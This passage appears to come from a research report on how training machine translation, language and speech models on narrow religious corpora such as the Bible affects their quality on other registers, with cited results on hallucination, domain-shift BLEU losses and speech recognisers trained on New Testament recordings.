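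A translation counted as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent. By this definition, the neural system hallucinated in 2% of sentences within its domain and 35% outside it, where the statistical system hallucinated in only 4%. In one case, the German for "But be subtle about it" became a statement about drug levels in patients with kidney damage. Most of the neural system's inadequate translations were not fluent enough to count as hallucinations, so a reader would have had some warning.

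Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained new models on the same medical text and had two other people judge the output. They found hallucinations in 33–35% of out-of-domain sentences and 1–2% of in-domain sentences, depending on the training settings. These results agree with the first count, which makes it unlikely that the count reflected only one person's judgement, although Sennrich took part in both studies.

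Wang and Sennrich traced some of the hallucinations to exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. During training, the model predicts each word after the correct preceding words, so it relies on them too much and does not learn to recover from a bad start. In use, the preceding words are its own output, which may be wrong.

One example comes from the Qur'an, where the German source means "So hearken not to those who deny". The medical model produced "Do not drive or use machines." The source does contain a negation, but after "Do not" the model seems to have continued as drug leaflets do. A model trained on scripture and used to translate leaflets could make the reverse error.

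A test of this explanation gave the model source sentences from outside its domain and compared the probabilities it assigned to the correct translation and to a random medical sentence of the same length. The model favoured the correct translation only for the first few words. After that, it gave the words of both about the same probability, so an output that started wrong would lose little further probability relative to the correct one.

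They then continued training with a different objective, minimum risk training. For each source sentence, the model produces several candidate translations ỹ. Software gives each candidate a penalty Δ according to how far it differs from the human translation y, and training reduces the average penalty,

Σ p(ỹ | x) · Δ(ỹ, y),

where the sum runs over the candidates. The model now learns from its own output, including its bad starts.

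The out-of-domain hallucination rate fell from 35% to 29% with one training setting and from 33% to 26% with the other. The average out-of-domain BLEU score rose by less than one point, and the in-domain score barely changed. About four fifths of the hallucinations remained, which fits the paper's conclusion that exposure bias is only "partially to blame".

How a model searches for the best translation also affects how often it hallucinates. Translation software keeps several partial translations at each step and drops the rest. When Wang and Sennrich raised the number kept from 1 to 50, hallucinations rose from 27% to 39% in the better of their two original models. Keeping more means that a hallucination with an improbable start can survive until its fluent later words raise its overall probability. Developers can lower the number without retraining the model, though keeping 4 gave the best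 BLEU score.

Wang and Sennrich had inferred the excessive reliance on earlier words without measuring it directly. Later in 2020, Voita and colleagues measured it by giving models the beginning of an unrelated sentence. The source sentence's share of influence on the models' predictions dropped sharply, even when the unrelated beginning was a single word. Minimum risk training reduced the drop. These results confirm the mechanism, but Voita and colleagues tested only ordinary English–French text, so they did not measure how many errors it causes in a new domain.

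The rate of 35% should not be carried over to present-day systems, which usually start from a pre-trained model.

### Narrowness, noise or scarcity

Noisy or scarce training data can also cause hallucinations. If many sentence pairs do not match, training rewards the model for fluent output that is unrelated to the source. If there are too few pairs, the model cannot learn which source words go with which translations. Voita and colleagues found that the source sentence's relative contribution to predictions grew as they increased the training data from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. Even their smallest corpus was about 130 times the size of the Dhao New Testament.

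Noise and scarcity can't fully explain the hallucinations in the medical experiments. Both should also cause hallucinations on unseen medical sentences, but the rate there was 2%, the same as for the human translations that Müller and colleagues mixed in as a check. Noise may still have contributed, because a model could learn stock sentences from mismatched pairs and produce them only when the source is unfamiliar.

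The Tangkhul systems' errors are harder to diagnose. The larger system turned "Today I will drink more water" into a sentence about drinking a little milk, and a verse that asks for help against the adversary into "Help the adversary". Milk is a common image of plenty in the Bible, which might explain the first error, but the second shows that the system also makes serious errors on scripture, so the Bible's influence may not be the cause. The smaller system repeated "acacia wood" over and over when translating another verse. Both systems learned from the same corpus, so the difference between them must come from the models.

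Three retraining experiments can separate the causes. Each changes one property of the corpus and counts the hallucinations again.

| Suspected cause | Expected on unseen verses | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Hallucinations, if many pairs are mismatched | Remove the mismatched pairs; for comparison, remove the same number at random |
| Scarcity | Hallucinations | Train on a quarter, half and all of the verses |
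| Narrowness | Few hallucinations | Replace some verses with the same amount of other text, and test on leaflets |

In the experiment on narrowness, the developer has to replace verses rather than add text, because adding text would also make the data less scarce. All three experiments need someone who knows both languages to read the output. With 100 sentences per system, a fall from 35% to 15% would stand out, but a fall from 35% to 29% could easily be chance. Wang and Sennrich had 500 sentences judged per system.

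## How much translation quality is lost outside the training register

Researchers usually measure the loss by training one system on each of several corpora, then testing every system on unseen text from every corpus. The scores form a table with one row per system and one column per test. Each row shows how far a system's quality falls when it translates text unlike its training data.

Part of that fall may only mean that the other text is harder to translate. Write s(A→B) for the score of a system trained on text A and tested on text B. The loss along a row then splits into two parts:

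s(A→A) − s(A→B) = [s(B→B) − s(A→B)] + [s(A→A) − s(B→B)].

The first bracket compares two systems on the same test, one with matching training text and one without, so it measures the quality lost by training on A instead of B. The second bracket is the difference between the two in-domain scores, which depends on how hard each text is and how much of it each system was trained on. A developer who has only the Dhao New Testament and a few translated leaflets can measure the left-hand side but neither bracket, because they have no system trained on leaflets for comparison.

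### One system for each of five domains

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested German–English systems on every combination of training and test domain. They trained a neural and a statistical system on each of five corpora, and another pair on all five combined. The table gives the BLEU scores of the neural systems and, in the last row, of the statistical system trained on the Qur'an.

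| Training text | Sentence pairs | Law | Medical | Software | Qur'an | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 715,372 | 31.1 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Medical | 1,104,752 | 3.9 | 39.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Software | 337,817 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 42.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Subtitles | 13,873,398 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 25.9 |
| All five | 16,511,760 | 30.5 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 17.9 | 26.4 |
| Qur'an | 480,421 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
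| Qur'an (statistical) | 480,421 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 18.8 | 5.5 |

The neural system trained on the Qur'an scored 15.9 BLEU on unseen Qur'an text and 1.0 or less on everything else. BLEU drops to almost nothing when hardly any four-word sequence matches the reference, so even a translation that scores 0.0 can contain correct words. Still, the output was useless. Given the German for "Look around you", the neural system produced "Take heed of your own souls" and the statistical system produced "And you see."

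The system trained on the Qur'an scored 15.9 points lower on medical text than on the Qur'an. It trailed the system trained on medical text by much more, since that system scored 39.4 on medical text. The first comparison understates the damage because every system scored low on the Qur'an, including the one trained on all five corpora.

It is harder to say whether the Qur'an system failed because its corpus was narrow or because it was small. Its corpus has about three times as many words as the software corpus (9.8 million against 3.0 million), yet it averaged less than 0.5 BLEU outside its domain, while the software system averaged 3.5. That difference looks like an effect of narrowness. But the Qur'an has only 6,236 verses in the usual numbering, so the corpus contains about 77 sentence pairs per verse, presumably because it matches several German translations with several English ones.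 It has less distinct content than the Dhao New Testament. The subtitle system did best outside its domain, but its corpus is both the largest and probably the most varied, so its result doesn't separate the effects of size and narrowness either.

Koehn and Knowles also tested the effect of corpus size separately. They trained English–Spanish systems on portions of one large corpus, from 0.4 million words up to 385.7 million, and tested them on news. With the smallest portion, the neural system scored 1.6 and the statistical one 16.4. Their scores were about equal at 15 million words, and with the largest portion the neural system scored 31.1 and the statistical one 28.4. When trained on the smallest portion, the neural system translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body and self-determination. A shortage of training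 text can therefore cause the same near-zero scores and unrelated output as a change of domain.

The neural systems in these results are outdated. They were recurrent networks, which the Transformer has since replaced, and they had no pre-training. Even among systems without pre-training, the size of the loss varies widely. Two years later, Müller and colleagues trained a medical system on about the same amount of medical text, and it scored 25.3 on law, compared with 3.9 for the earlier medical system. The two groups may not have used the same test sentences, which could account for some of the difference. Later researchers have also tested Llama 2, a pre-trained language model, on the same German domains.

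### From religious text to African news

The broadest evidence on religious text for pre-trained systems comes from *A Few Thousand Translations Go A Long Way!* (Adelani, Alabi and colleagues, 2022), which collected news translations between English or French and 16 African languages. For 11 of the languages, professionals translated text from local news sites and native speakers checked their work. Most of the news training sets contain between 2,000 and 7,000 sentence pairs.

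The team fine-tuned M2M-100, a model pre-trained to translate between 100 languages, on religious text alone and tested it on both religious text and news. All the systems did much worse on news. For the seven languages whose loss the paper discusses, the table shows the drop in BLEU from religious text to news as a share of the score on religious text. The last column is from a separate experiment, in which the team fine-tuned M2M-100 on news alone and had it translate news into the African language.

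| Language | Religious corpus | Sentence pairs | Language known to M2M-100 | BLEU lost on news | BLEU on news after training on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghomálá' | New Testament | 8,000 | no | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Bambara | Bible | 28,000 | no | 93.5% | 22.7 |
| Luo | Bible | 31,000 | no | 93.5% | 11.5 |
| Setswana | JW300 | 870,000 | yes | 71% | 24.7 |
| Swahili | JW300 | 872,000 | yes | 69.3% | 26.7 |
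| isiZulu | JW300 | 667,000 | yes | 67% | 21.0 |
| Naija | JW300 | 23,000 | no | 59.3% | 33.9 |

Adelani and colleagues conclude that the loss shrinks as the religious corpus grows. Their results mostly fit that pattern, but the languages also differ in other ways. The three with the heaviest losses have small corpora made up entirely of scripture, and M2M-100's original training did not include those languages. Setswana, Swahili and isiZulu have large corpora that include magazine articles, and the original training covered all three. Any of these differences could explain the smaller loss. Naija, or Nigerian Pidgin, is an exception, with a small corpus and the smallest loss of all, which the team attributes to its similarity to English, the source language.

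An experiment with isiZulu alone could isolate the effect of corpus size. The developer would draw 8,000, 30,000 and 200,000 pairs at random from the JW300 text, train a system on each sample and repeat the two tests. If the loss rose above 90% for the smallest sample, corpus size would be enough to explain the Ghomálá' result.

The percentage losses should also be compared with the scores of systems trained on news. On Ghomálá' news, even the news-trained system scored only 2.9, so the 95.5% loss is weak evidence about the New Testament as training text. The Bambara result is much stronger evidence. Even if the Bible-trained system had scored 50 on verses, a 93.5% loss would have left it with about 3 on news. The same model trained on 3,302 news sentences scored 22.7. Scarcity cannot explain this difference, because the news corpus was one eighth the size. The news-trained model scored several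 times higher because it learned from the right kind of text. Some of the advantage may be specific to one website, since the Bambara training and test sentences both came from Maliweb, a Malian news site.

Two translations show what the Bible-trained systems got wrong. A Luganda sentence saying that Murasaki Shikibu wrote the world's first full novel was translated into English as "And Murshach Shikib writes a full scroll of the first in all the earth." A Bambara sentence about a political transition that rests on three pillars became a French sentence about "the power of the middle" resting on three locusts. Adelani and colleagues describe such output as roughly capturing the meaning in biblical terms. That description fits the sentence about the novel, but a reader could not recover the original from the French one. After the team added news to the training text, the translations had a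 book in place of the scroll and pillars in place of the locusts.

### What a few thousand news sentences added

The team also varied the amount of news text for Bambara, Igbo and Swahili. In all three languages, 2,500 news pairs were enough for a fine-tuned pre-trained model to beat a Transformer trained from scratch on a larger corpus of religious text and news. The religious part of the Igbo corpus alone has 415,000 pairs. This is encouraging for anyone with a small budget for translators, but the winning model had both pre-training and a better match between training and test text, so the result doesn't show how much the news sentences contributed by themselves.

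The versions of M2M-100 compared here share the same pre-training. The scores below are averages for translating news into the 16 African languages.

| Fine-tuning text | Average BLEU on news |
|---|---|
| News only | 15.4 |
| Religious text and news together | 15.2 |
| Religious text, then news | 16.3 |
| Both together, then news again | 16.7 |

Mixing in the religious text did not raise the average score, even though most languages had many times more religious text than news. The average rose slightly when the model finished its training on news. The gains varied widely between languages. The best of these methods raised the score from 24.7 to 31.9 for Setswana, but only from 26.7 to 27.3 for Swahili, which had almost exactly as much religious text. Swahili had over 30,000 news pairs to Setswana's 2,100, and M2M-100 had already seen far more Swahili than Setswana in pre-training. Religious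 text seems to help most when the model still has some of the language itself to learn.

News-trained systems also lose quality on other text. Adelani and colleagues tested such systems on Wikipedia sentences and religious text, and the systems scored lower on the religious text in all eight languages, in both directions. From English to Igbo, the system scored 19.9 spBLEU on Wikipedia and 10.3 on religious text. Before training on news, the same model, M2M-100, scored 2.8 and 1.0. Training on a few thousand news sentences therefore improved Igbo translation in both registers, though the gain was smaller on religious text. The team did not test how systems trained on religious text perform on Wikipedia, which would have shown whether news is the better general-purpose training text.

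Even a news corpus can be a poor match for the news a system needs to translate. Adelani (2022) repeats the experiments in a doctoral thesis, *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, and points out that the Hausa news corpus was made in Iran, far from where Hausa speakers live. Adelani added 2,767 newly translated sentences from sites with more Nigerian and West African news, which nearly doubled the training set, but M2M-100's English-to-Hausa score rose only from 16.0 to 16.3. The test sentences still came from the Iranian corpus, so the test could not show whether the system had become better at translating Nigerian news.

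### A high score on a mixed test set

The same problem affects the Tangkhul study, one of the most recent on a mostly biblical corpus. Vashai and Maiti fine-tuned ByT5, a pre-trained model that reads text byte by byte, and report 39.97 BLEU for translation into English. That score is high for a language that previously had almost no digital resources, but it is not good evidence that biblical text can be enough.

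The test set has the same mixture as the training set. In the original spreadsheet, stories and conversation start at row 31,095, so they make up about a fifth of the corpus if cleaning removed few rows. The paper gives no separate scores for them. Suppose the system scored 48 on verses and 6 on the rest. Treating BLEU as a simple average, the overall score would be

0.81 × 48 + 0.19 × 6 ≈ 40.

The published score would also be 40 if the system did equally well on both, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases. Conversational text probably has even less weight than this, because BLEU counts words and conversational sentences tend to be short.

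The test set also overlaps with the training data. The team set aside 5% of the corpus for validation and 5% for testing, 3,834 sentences in total. The main results are for 3,856 sentences, so at least 22 must have been in training. The paper describes this larger set as 10% of the full corpus. If the team drew it without regard to the earlier split, about nine in ten of its sentences were in training, and the score would mostly measure how well the model remembers them.

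Vashai and Maiti also read 100 of the translations and give examples of errors in casual speech, such as "Stop hanging out at night", which the system turned into "No night exploration again?" They warn that the system may do poorly on modern text, but they don't say how many of the errors were in conversation and how many were in verses. Since they know where the conversational rows begin, they could score those rows separately without translating anything new. To learn how well the system would translate if trained only on the Bible, they would also have to retrain it without the stories and conversation.

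### Newspapers, fiction and equal amounts of text

Parsing, an older problem, most clearly separates the effects of narrow training data from those of scarce training data. A parser works out a sentence's grammatical structure by grouping its words into phrases. Researchers long trained English parsers on the *Wall Street Journal* because linguists had marked the phrases in about 40,000 of its sentences by hand. Parsers are graded with a score called F, which combines the share of the parser's phrases that are correct with the share of the correct phrases that it finds.

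Gildea (2001), in *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance*, tested such a parser on the Brown corpus, a collection of American prose whose annotated sections are mostly fiction, including mysteries, romances and humour. McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006) report the scores in *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation*.

| Training text | Test text | F score |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | *Wall Street Journal* | 86.4 |
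| *Wall Street Journal* | Brown | 80.6 |
| Brown | Brown | 84.0 |
| Both | Brown | 84.3 |

The newspaper parser's score fell 5.8 points, from 86.4 on newspaper text to 80.6 on the Brown corpus. A parser trained on Brown text scored 84.0 on that corpus, so 3.4 points of the loss come from training on newspaper text. The other 2.4 points are the gap between the two parsers' in-domain scores. Comparing only the newspaper parser's two scores would have overstated the effect of the training text by more than half.

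A shortage of training data can't explain the 3.4-point difference, because the Brown training set has only about 20,000 sentences, half as many as the newspaper's. Adding the newspaper text to the Brown training set raised the parser's score by only 0.3 points.

More newspaper text can still help. McClosky and colleagues started from a stronger parser, which scored 82.9 on Brown after training on the *Wall Street Journal*. They used it, together with a second program that picks the best of its candidate analyses, to parse 2.5 million unmarked sentences from the *Los Angeles Times*. Then they retrained the parser on this output along with the original text. Without the second program, the retrained parser scored 87.1, slightly more than the 86.7 of a parser trained on Brown, although its training included no marked sentences of fiction. The original newspaper corpus must have lacked many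 constructions that occur in both news and fiction, so some of the apparent effect of its narrow register was due to having too little text. The *Los Angeles Times* also covers more than business, which may have made the training text broader. A developer who already has the whole Bible has no comparable reserve of additional scripture.

*The Domain Dependence of Parsing* held the amount of training text roughly constant. Sekine used an earlier edition of the annotated Brown corpus and trained each parser on about 24 samples of 2,000 words, drawn from a single genre, from fiction, from non-fiction or from all eight genres in the experiment. On news reports, the parser trained on news reports found 66.6% of the phrases, and the one trained on fiction found 62.2%. On romances, the parser trained on romances found 66.4%, and the one trained on non-fiction found 62.4%. Training on the wrong kind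 of text therefore lowered the share of phrases found by about four percentage points. Sekine gave every parser the same general dictionary, so this figure excludes the effect of missing words, which would also harm a translation system.

Sekine also increased the amount of text to find how much of a broader corpus was needed to equal a matching one. For news reports, it took three to four times as much non-fiction, or text from all genres, to equal 24 matching samples. About a quarter of the non-fiction was itself news reports, so 92 samples of it contained roughly as many news reports as the matching corpus did, and the other 69 samples had added almost nothing. Romances needed less than twice as much fiction, because the fiction genres resemble each other in structure. For a developer who wants to translate leaflets, this suggests that a few hundred pages of mixed secular prose could help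 less than a much smaller set of instructions.

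## Large language models and the register of their pre-training text

Most of the systems that scored near zero outside their domain had been trained on a single corpus. Developers now often start from a large language model already trained on vast amounts of web text. That text includes leaflets and court rulings as well as scripture, at least in English, so a model fine-tuned on verses may still handle other kinds of text. How much this helps depends on how well the broader knowledge survives fine-tuning and whether it extends to a language like Dhao.

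### Llama 2 on five domains

In *Salute the Classic*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, to revisit Koehn and Knowles's German–English experiment. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on one domain at a time (law, medicine, software, the Qur'an or film subtitles). They wrote each sentence pair as an instruction to translate and added a public set of general instructions and answers to the training data. For comparison, they trained ordinary translation Transformers from scratch.

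The fine-tuned models outperformed the Transformers both inside and outside their training domain, but their scores still fell sharply when the domain changed. In the worst case the paper describes, "Koran-to-Law", they fell by 40.0 BLEU points and 14.4 COMET points.

The 40-point drop is probably measured from the 62.0 that the law-trained model scored on law, which would make it a comparison of two models on the same legal test. The wording sounds as if a model trained on the Qur'an scored 40 points lower on law than on the Qur'an, but that is very unlikely because the systems in the earlier experiments scored below 20 on the Qur'an. The table therefore uses the first reading. Its last row is calculated from the two declines, and the Transformer's scores are calculated from its reported distance to Llama 2.

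| Model | Fine-tuned or trained on | BLEU on law | COMET on law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer from scratch | law | about 59 | about 83 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | law | 62.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | law | 63.9 | 88.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Qur'an | about 22 | about 74 |

Koehn and Knowles's neural system trained on the Qur'an scored 0.4 on law, compared with 31.1 for the law-trained one. With Llama 2, the loss grew from 30.7 to 40.0 points but fell from 99% to about 65% of the matching system's score. The percentage gives a better idea of what changed, since a score of 22 means many phrases match the reference and a score of 0.4 means almost none do. However, the two experiments used different test sentences, and Llama 2 may have seen some of these public texts during pre-training.

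COMET scores for useless output can be well above zero, so the COMET loss may be more serious than it looks. In the same paper, a model that could hardly write Hebrew scored 0.7 BLEU and 57.4 COMET when translating into it. If the floor is about 57, the Qur'an-trained model lost nearly half of its advantage over that floor on law. This estimate is rough because the floor comes from another language pair.

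The paper's sample translations show that the errors have changed too. In one German sentence, pipettes must stay in their intact "Folienverpackung" (foil packaging). "Folie" can also mean a presentation slide, and the models trained on software and subtitles translated the word as "slide pack" and "slide wraps". The Qur'an-trained model's output was "The pipettes must be kept in sterile packaging." This is natural medical English, but it adds sterility, which the source doesn't mention, and omits the requirement that the packaging be intact.

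The Qur'an-trained model also translated a film line about examining a crime scene as "If you do not, you will not be able to help her," which omits the crime scene entirely. Koehn and Knowles's system had translated "Look around you" as a warning about souls. Any reader would question that warning in a leaflet, but a nurse would have less reason to doubt the sentence about sterile packaging. The paper prints only three source sentences, too few to show how common such errors are.

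### What a larger model changed

Pang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. After training on law, it scored 1.9 BLEU points higher on law than the smaller version. They take this as a sign that stronger models can reduce the domain problem. But this is an in-domain score, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the Qur'an-trained and law-trained models narrowed. The gap would be unchanged if the Qur'an-trained model also improved by 1.9 points.

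Model size made a clearer difference when one model covered all five domains. With 7 billion parameters, the model fine-tuned on all five scored 1.7 BLEU points lower on the Qur'an than the model fine-tuned only on the Qur'an. With 13 billion, the gap was 0.3 points, and the model fine-tuned on all five beat the specialised models in the other four domains. A developer with scripture, news and health text therefore has less reason to fine-tune a separate model for each when the model is large.

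Rare words remained difficult, and pre-training did not make up for having fewer translation examples. In a separate test on general text, the smaller Llama 2 correctly translated 35% of German words with a frequency of three or four, while a Transformer trained from scratch correctly translated 42%. The test had only 28 such words, and the Transformer had learned from 100 times as many sentence pairs.

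All of this concerns translation into English, which makes up 89.7% of Llama 2's pre-training text. German makes up 0.17%, and Hebrew less than 0.005%. Pang and colleagues also tested ALMA-7B and TowerInstruct-7B, two multilingual models that other teams had built on Llama 2. Both models scored about 30 BLEU into German, but 0.7 and 2.5 respectively into Hebrew. Llama 2 reached 19.8 after Pang and colleagues fine-tuned it on English–Hebrew sentence pairs.

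For the clinic, pre-training probably helps more with reading the English leaflet than with writing the Dhao one, because all the Dhao in the model's training data is still scripture.

### Pre-training on one register at a time

Whereas the Llama 2 experiment varied only the fine-tuning text, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) varied the pre-training text in *Register Always Matters*. They used English because it has enough text in every register to train a model on that register alone. The text came from a large web collection in which software had labelled each document by register. For each register, they trained a 1.71-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, repeating documents if the register had fewer tokens than that.

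This comes close to comparing registers on equal amounts of text, which is impossible in most small languages. Even the smallest register, lyrics, had 20 billion tokens, so differences between the models are weak evidence about the effects of scarcity.

The tests were nine sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as school science, social situations and handling physical objects. The table gives each model's average accuracy at the end of training.

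| Pre-training text | Typical contents | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best mixture | instructions, descriptions, opinion | 47.5% |
| Instructive-informational | documents labelled as both instructions and information | 46.5% |
| All registers | random sample of the collection | 45.7% |
| Description | descriptions of things and people | 45.2% |
| Opinion | reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 44.7% |
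| How-to | recipes, instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative | news, blogs | 44.1% |
| Informational | wikis, information sites | 43.7% |
| Discussion | forums | 43.1% |
| Spoken | interviews, speeches | 42.2% |
| News | news articles only | 41.8% |
| Persuasion | advertisements, commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | automatically translated pages | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | song lyrics, poems | 35.8% |

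The differences between the models' final scores are more substantial when compared with how much a model improves after early training. The model trained on all registers scored 34.2% after its first 2 billion tokens and gained 11.6 points over the rest of its training. The news model finished 4.0 points below it, a gap about a third the size of that gain. The lyrics model gained only 3.5 points after its first 2 billion tokens, though none of the tests measures what lyrics might teach.

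The news model did worse than Myntti and colleagues expected, and they note that this conflicts with another 2025 study. Writing quality can't fully explain the scores, because the forum model scored higher than the news model even though news articles are usually better edited than forum posts. What each test measures seems to matter more. The how-to model beat almost all the others on questions about physical objects but was among the worst on the broad test of school and professional subjects. The informational model led on that test and on school science but did moderately or poorly elsewhere. The narrative model did well on questions about social situations but was barely better than guessing on the harder science questions.

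A ranking of registers therefore depends on the choice of tests. If the tests had covered current politics, news might well have ranked near the top. A developer who wants a model for health advice should rank candidate texts by how well models trained on them give health advice, not by an average like this one.

Mixing registers helped up to a point. A mixture of instructions and descriptions scored 46.6%, and adding opinion raised this to 47.5%. Adding narrative then lowered it to 47.2%, and adding forum discussion as well lowered it to 46.4%. The total stayed at about 100 billion tokens, so each addition left less room for the other registers. The last drop may mean that forum text is harmful, or only that it displaced text more useful for these tests. Since the team trained one model per mixture, differences of less than a point could also be due to chance.

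The opinion class includes sermons, but it also covers reviews and blogs, and the paper gives no separate result for sermons. The good result for opinion therefore doesn't show that religious text works well as training data. None of the main classes is scripture. The experiment tested only whether models choose the right answer, not how they write, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on a single register writes everything in that register.

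### When the right answer is improbable text

A language model learns which texts are probable, and this can affect its answers even in tasks where probability should not matter, such as decoding a shift cipher. The cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so decoding follows an exact rule and has one right answer.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave such ciphers to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable. Its accuracy when reversing a list of words also fell, from 97% for probable answers to 53% for improbable ones.

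Bayes' rule suggests why, as it did for "tablets". A program that decodes perfectly rules out every wrong answer, so the right one's probability as text doesn't matter. But a language model decodes imperfectly and leaves some probability for wrong answers. If the code favours the right answer over a wrong one by 1,000 to 1, but the wrong one is 10,000 times as probable as text, the wrong answer ends up 10 times as probable as the right one.

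In one example, the correct decoding was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 produced this sentence when the shift was 13 places, which is by far the more common shift online. With a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This output is fluent but almost unrelated to the source, much like the hallucinations of the medical translation systems.

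In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings of letters, which contain no evidence for any shift, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the 26 possible shifts. A model without preferences would spread its probability evenly. All three models clearly favoured some shifts, and each had its own pattern. Because no answer was right, the experiment shows that the models have such preferences but not how many errors these preferences cause.

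Training a model to reason reduces the problem. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated part of their earlier work with a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The model decoded 92% of the shift ciphers with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable. It also tended to write longer reasoning for improbable answers, even when it got them right.

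That version of o1 is now two years old, and newer reasoning models may do much better. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a system could also run code, which would decode any shift cipher perfectly. Translation has no rule comparable to a shift cipher's, so the probabilities the model has learned will always affect the result to some extent.

A model whose only Dhao text is scripture will assign low probability to a correct Dhao sentence about refrigerating medicine. The cipher results suggest that it will make more errors on such sentences than on verses, even when it interprets the English correctly. This is an inference, because the improbable answers in the experiments were often jumbled English words, whereas a medicine leaflet is coherent and unfamiliar only in subject and style.

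*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) examines whether a model's own probabilities can warn of wrong answers, using models of up to about 8 billion parameters and six sets of test questions. Within most sets, answers to which a model gave a higher probability were more often correct. But changing the settings so that the model produced more probable answers did not reliably improve accuracy. Among several answers to the same question, the most probable was not consistently the best.

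These results do not directly test McCoy and colleagues' claim, because Zenn and Geiping measured the probability of the model's own answer given the question, not how common the correct answer is as text. They found a stronger link between probability and correctness where the model was more accurate, so the warning may be least reliable in a language the model handles badly. The clinic therefore still needs a Dhao reader to check translations, even those with a high probability.

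### Religious completions in Twi

The clearest example of religious text showing up in a language model's output comes from Twi, a major language of Ghana. *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* took a model pre-trained on over 100 languages, none of them Ghanaian, and fine-tuned it on the Twi part of JW300. The model fills in a missing word instead of continuing a text. For a sentence meaning "This presented a difficult problem for ___", its five most probable completions translate as "me", "Adam", "him", "the house" and "Satan".

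These names fairly clearly came from JW300, the source of all the Twi used for fine-tuning. Even this broader kind of religious text affected the model's output, and pre-training in many other languages did not prevent it.

*Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* cites the example as evidence that a model trained on JW300 "frequently" produces biblical names, but the evidence for "frequently" is weak. The team printed results for only two sentences, and the completions for the other one, "This situation made my father ___", contain no biblical names. Adam is also an ordinary first name, so Satan is the only unmistakable biblical name among the ten completions. The team also did not compare the model with one trained on secular Twi.

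The model dates from 2021 and has about 135 million parameters, so it is a poor guide to how current models write Twi. To check a current model, a developer can ask it for 50 short texts in Twi, and 50 in English, on each of several everyday subjects, such as a message to a landlord, a notice about a late bus and instructions for a fever medicine. Readers who know the language then mark religious names, biblical phrases and sermon-like wording in each set, without seeing which model or prompt produced the text. The English set shows how much religious language to expect from the subjects themselves. If the Twi texts contain much more, the developer can repeat the test with secular Twi examples in the prompt to see whether the model can follow another register.

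## Speech systems trained on scripture readings

A speech recogniser, which turns a recording into text, can use the sound of a word as well as the surrounding text, whereas a language model filling a gap in a Twi sentence has only the surrounding text. But for over a thousand languages, the main training data for a recogniser is a recording of someone reading the New Testament, which is even narrower than the text used to train most translation systems.

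### Why the recordings exist and what they lack

A speech recogniser learns from recordings with matching transcripts. Before 2023, the large multilingual collections of such recordings covered about 100 languages, but Bible organisations had material in many more. *Snow Mountain* (2022), which presents Bible recordings in ten languages of northern India, describes an effort to record the Bible in parallel with the effort to translate it.

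Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) project used these recordings in 2023. According to *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, the team gathered 55,000 hours of New Testament readings in 1,362 languages and could match 44,700 of those hours, in 1,107 languages, to a written text. Software aligned the audio with the verses and cut each chapter into clips of about 12 seconds. Because some readers paraphrase, the team then trained a recogniser on half of each recording, ran it on the other half and discarded the clips it transcribed badly. This left an average of 32 hours per language for training.

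The text is always the New Testament, and 147 of the recordings lack some of its chapters. It is read aloud, almost always by one person and often by a man. For 38% of the languages, the only version has background music. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025), a report on Meta's later recogniser for over 1,600 languages, similarly criticises an earlier collection of Bible recordings for lacking variety in domain, reading style and speakers.

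The usual score is the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the number of characters in the correct transcript. The MMS team's final recogniser averaged 2.1% across the 1,107 languages. The test recordings, normally of the Gospel of John, came from the same source as the training recordings and often had the same voice. The 2.1% is therefore an in-domain score for the text and often for the speaker as well.

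The team also tested how well recognisers worked across domains in 18 languages. For each language, it trained one recogniser on ten hours of Bible readings and another on ten hours of Common Voice, which volunteers record, then tested both on FLEURS, a collection of Wikipedia sentences read aloud. The average error rate was 12.2% after Bible training and 9.3% after Common Voice training. This loss is much smaller than that of the Bible-trained translation systems on African news.

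The 2.9-point difference reflects other advantages of Common Voice as well as register. Common Voice has many speakers, and its volunteers mostly read Wikipedia text, which is also what FLEURS contains. The pre-training data for the model behind both recognisers also included Common Voice audio.

### How the audio limits the distortion

In translation, a model's habits can take over when the source is unfamiliar, because it chooses each word partly from the words it has already written. The MMS recogniser works differently. It divides the recording into slices, one every 20 milliseconds, and gives every letter a probability for each slice, along with a blank symbol for "no new letter". Merging repeated letters and then removing the blanks turns a sequence such as "ttaa–b" into "tab". The probability of a transcript y for a recording x is

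p(y | x) = Σ p(π₁ | x) · p(π₂ | x) · … · p(π_T | x),

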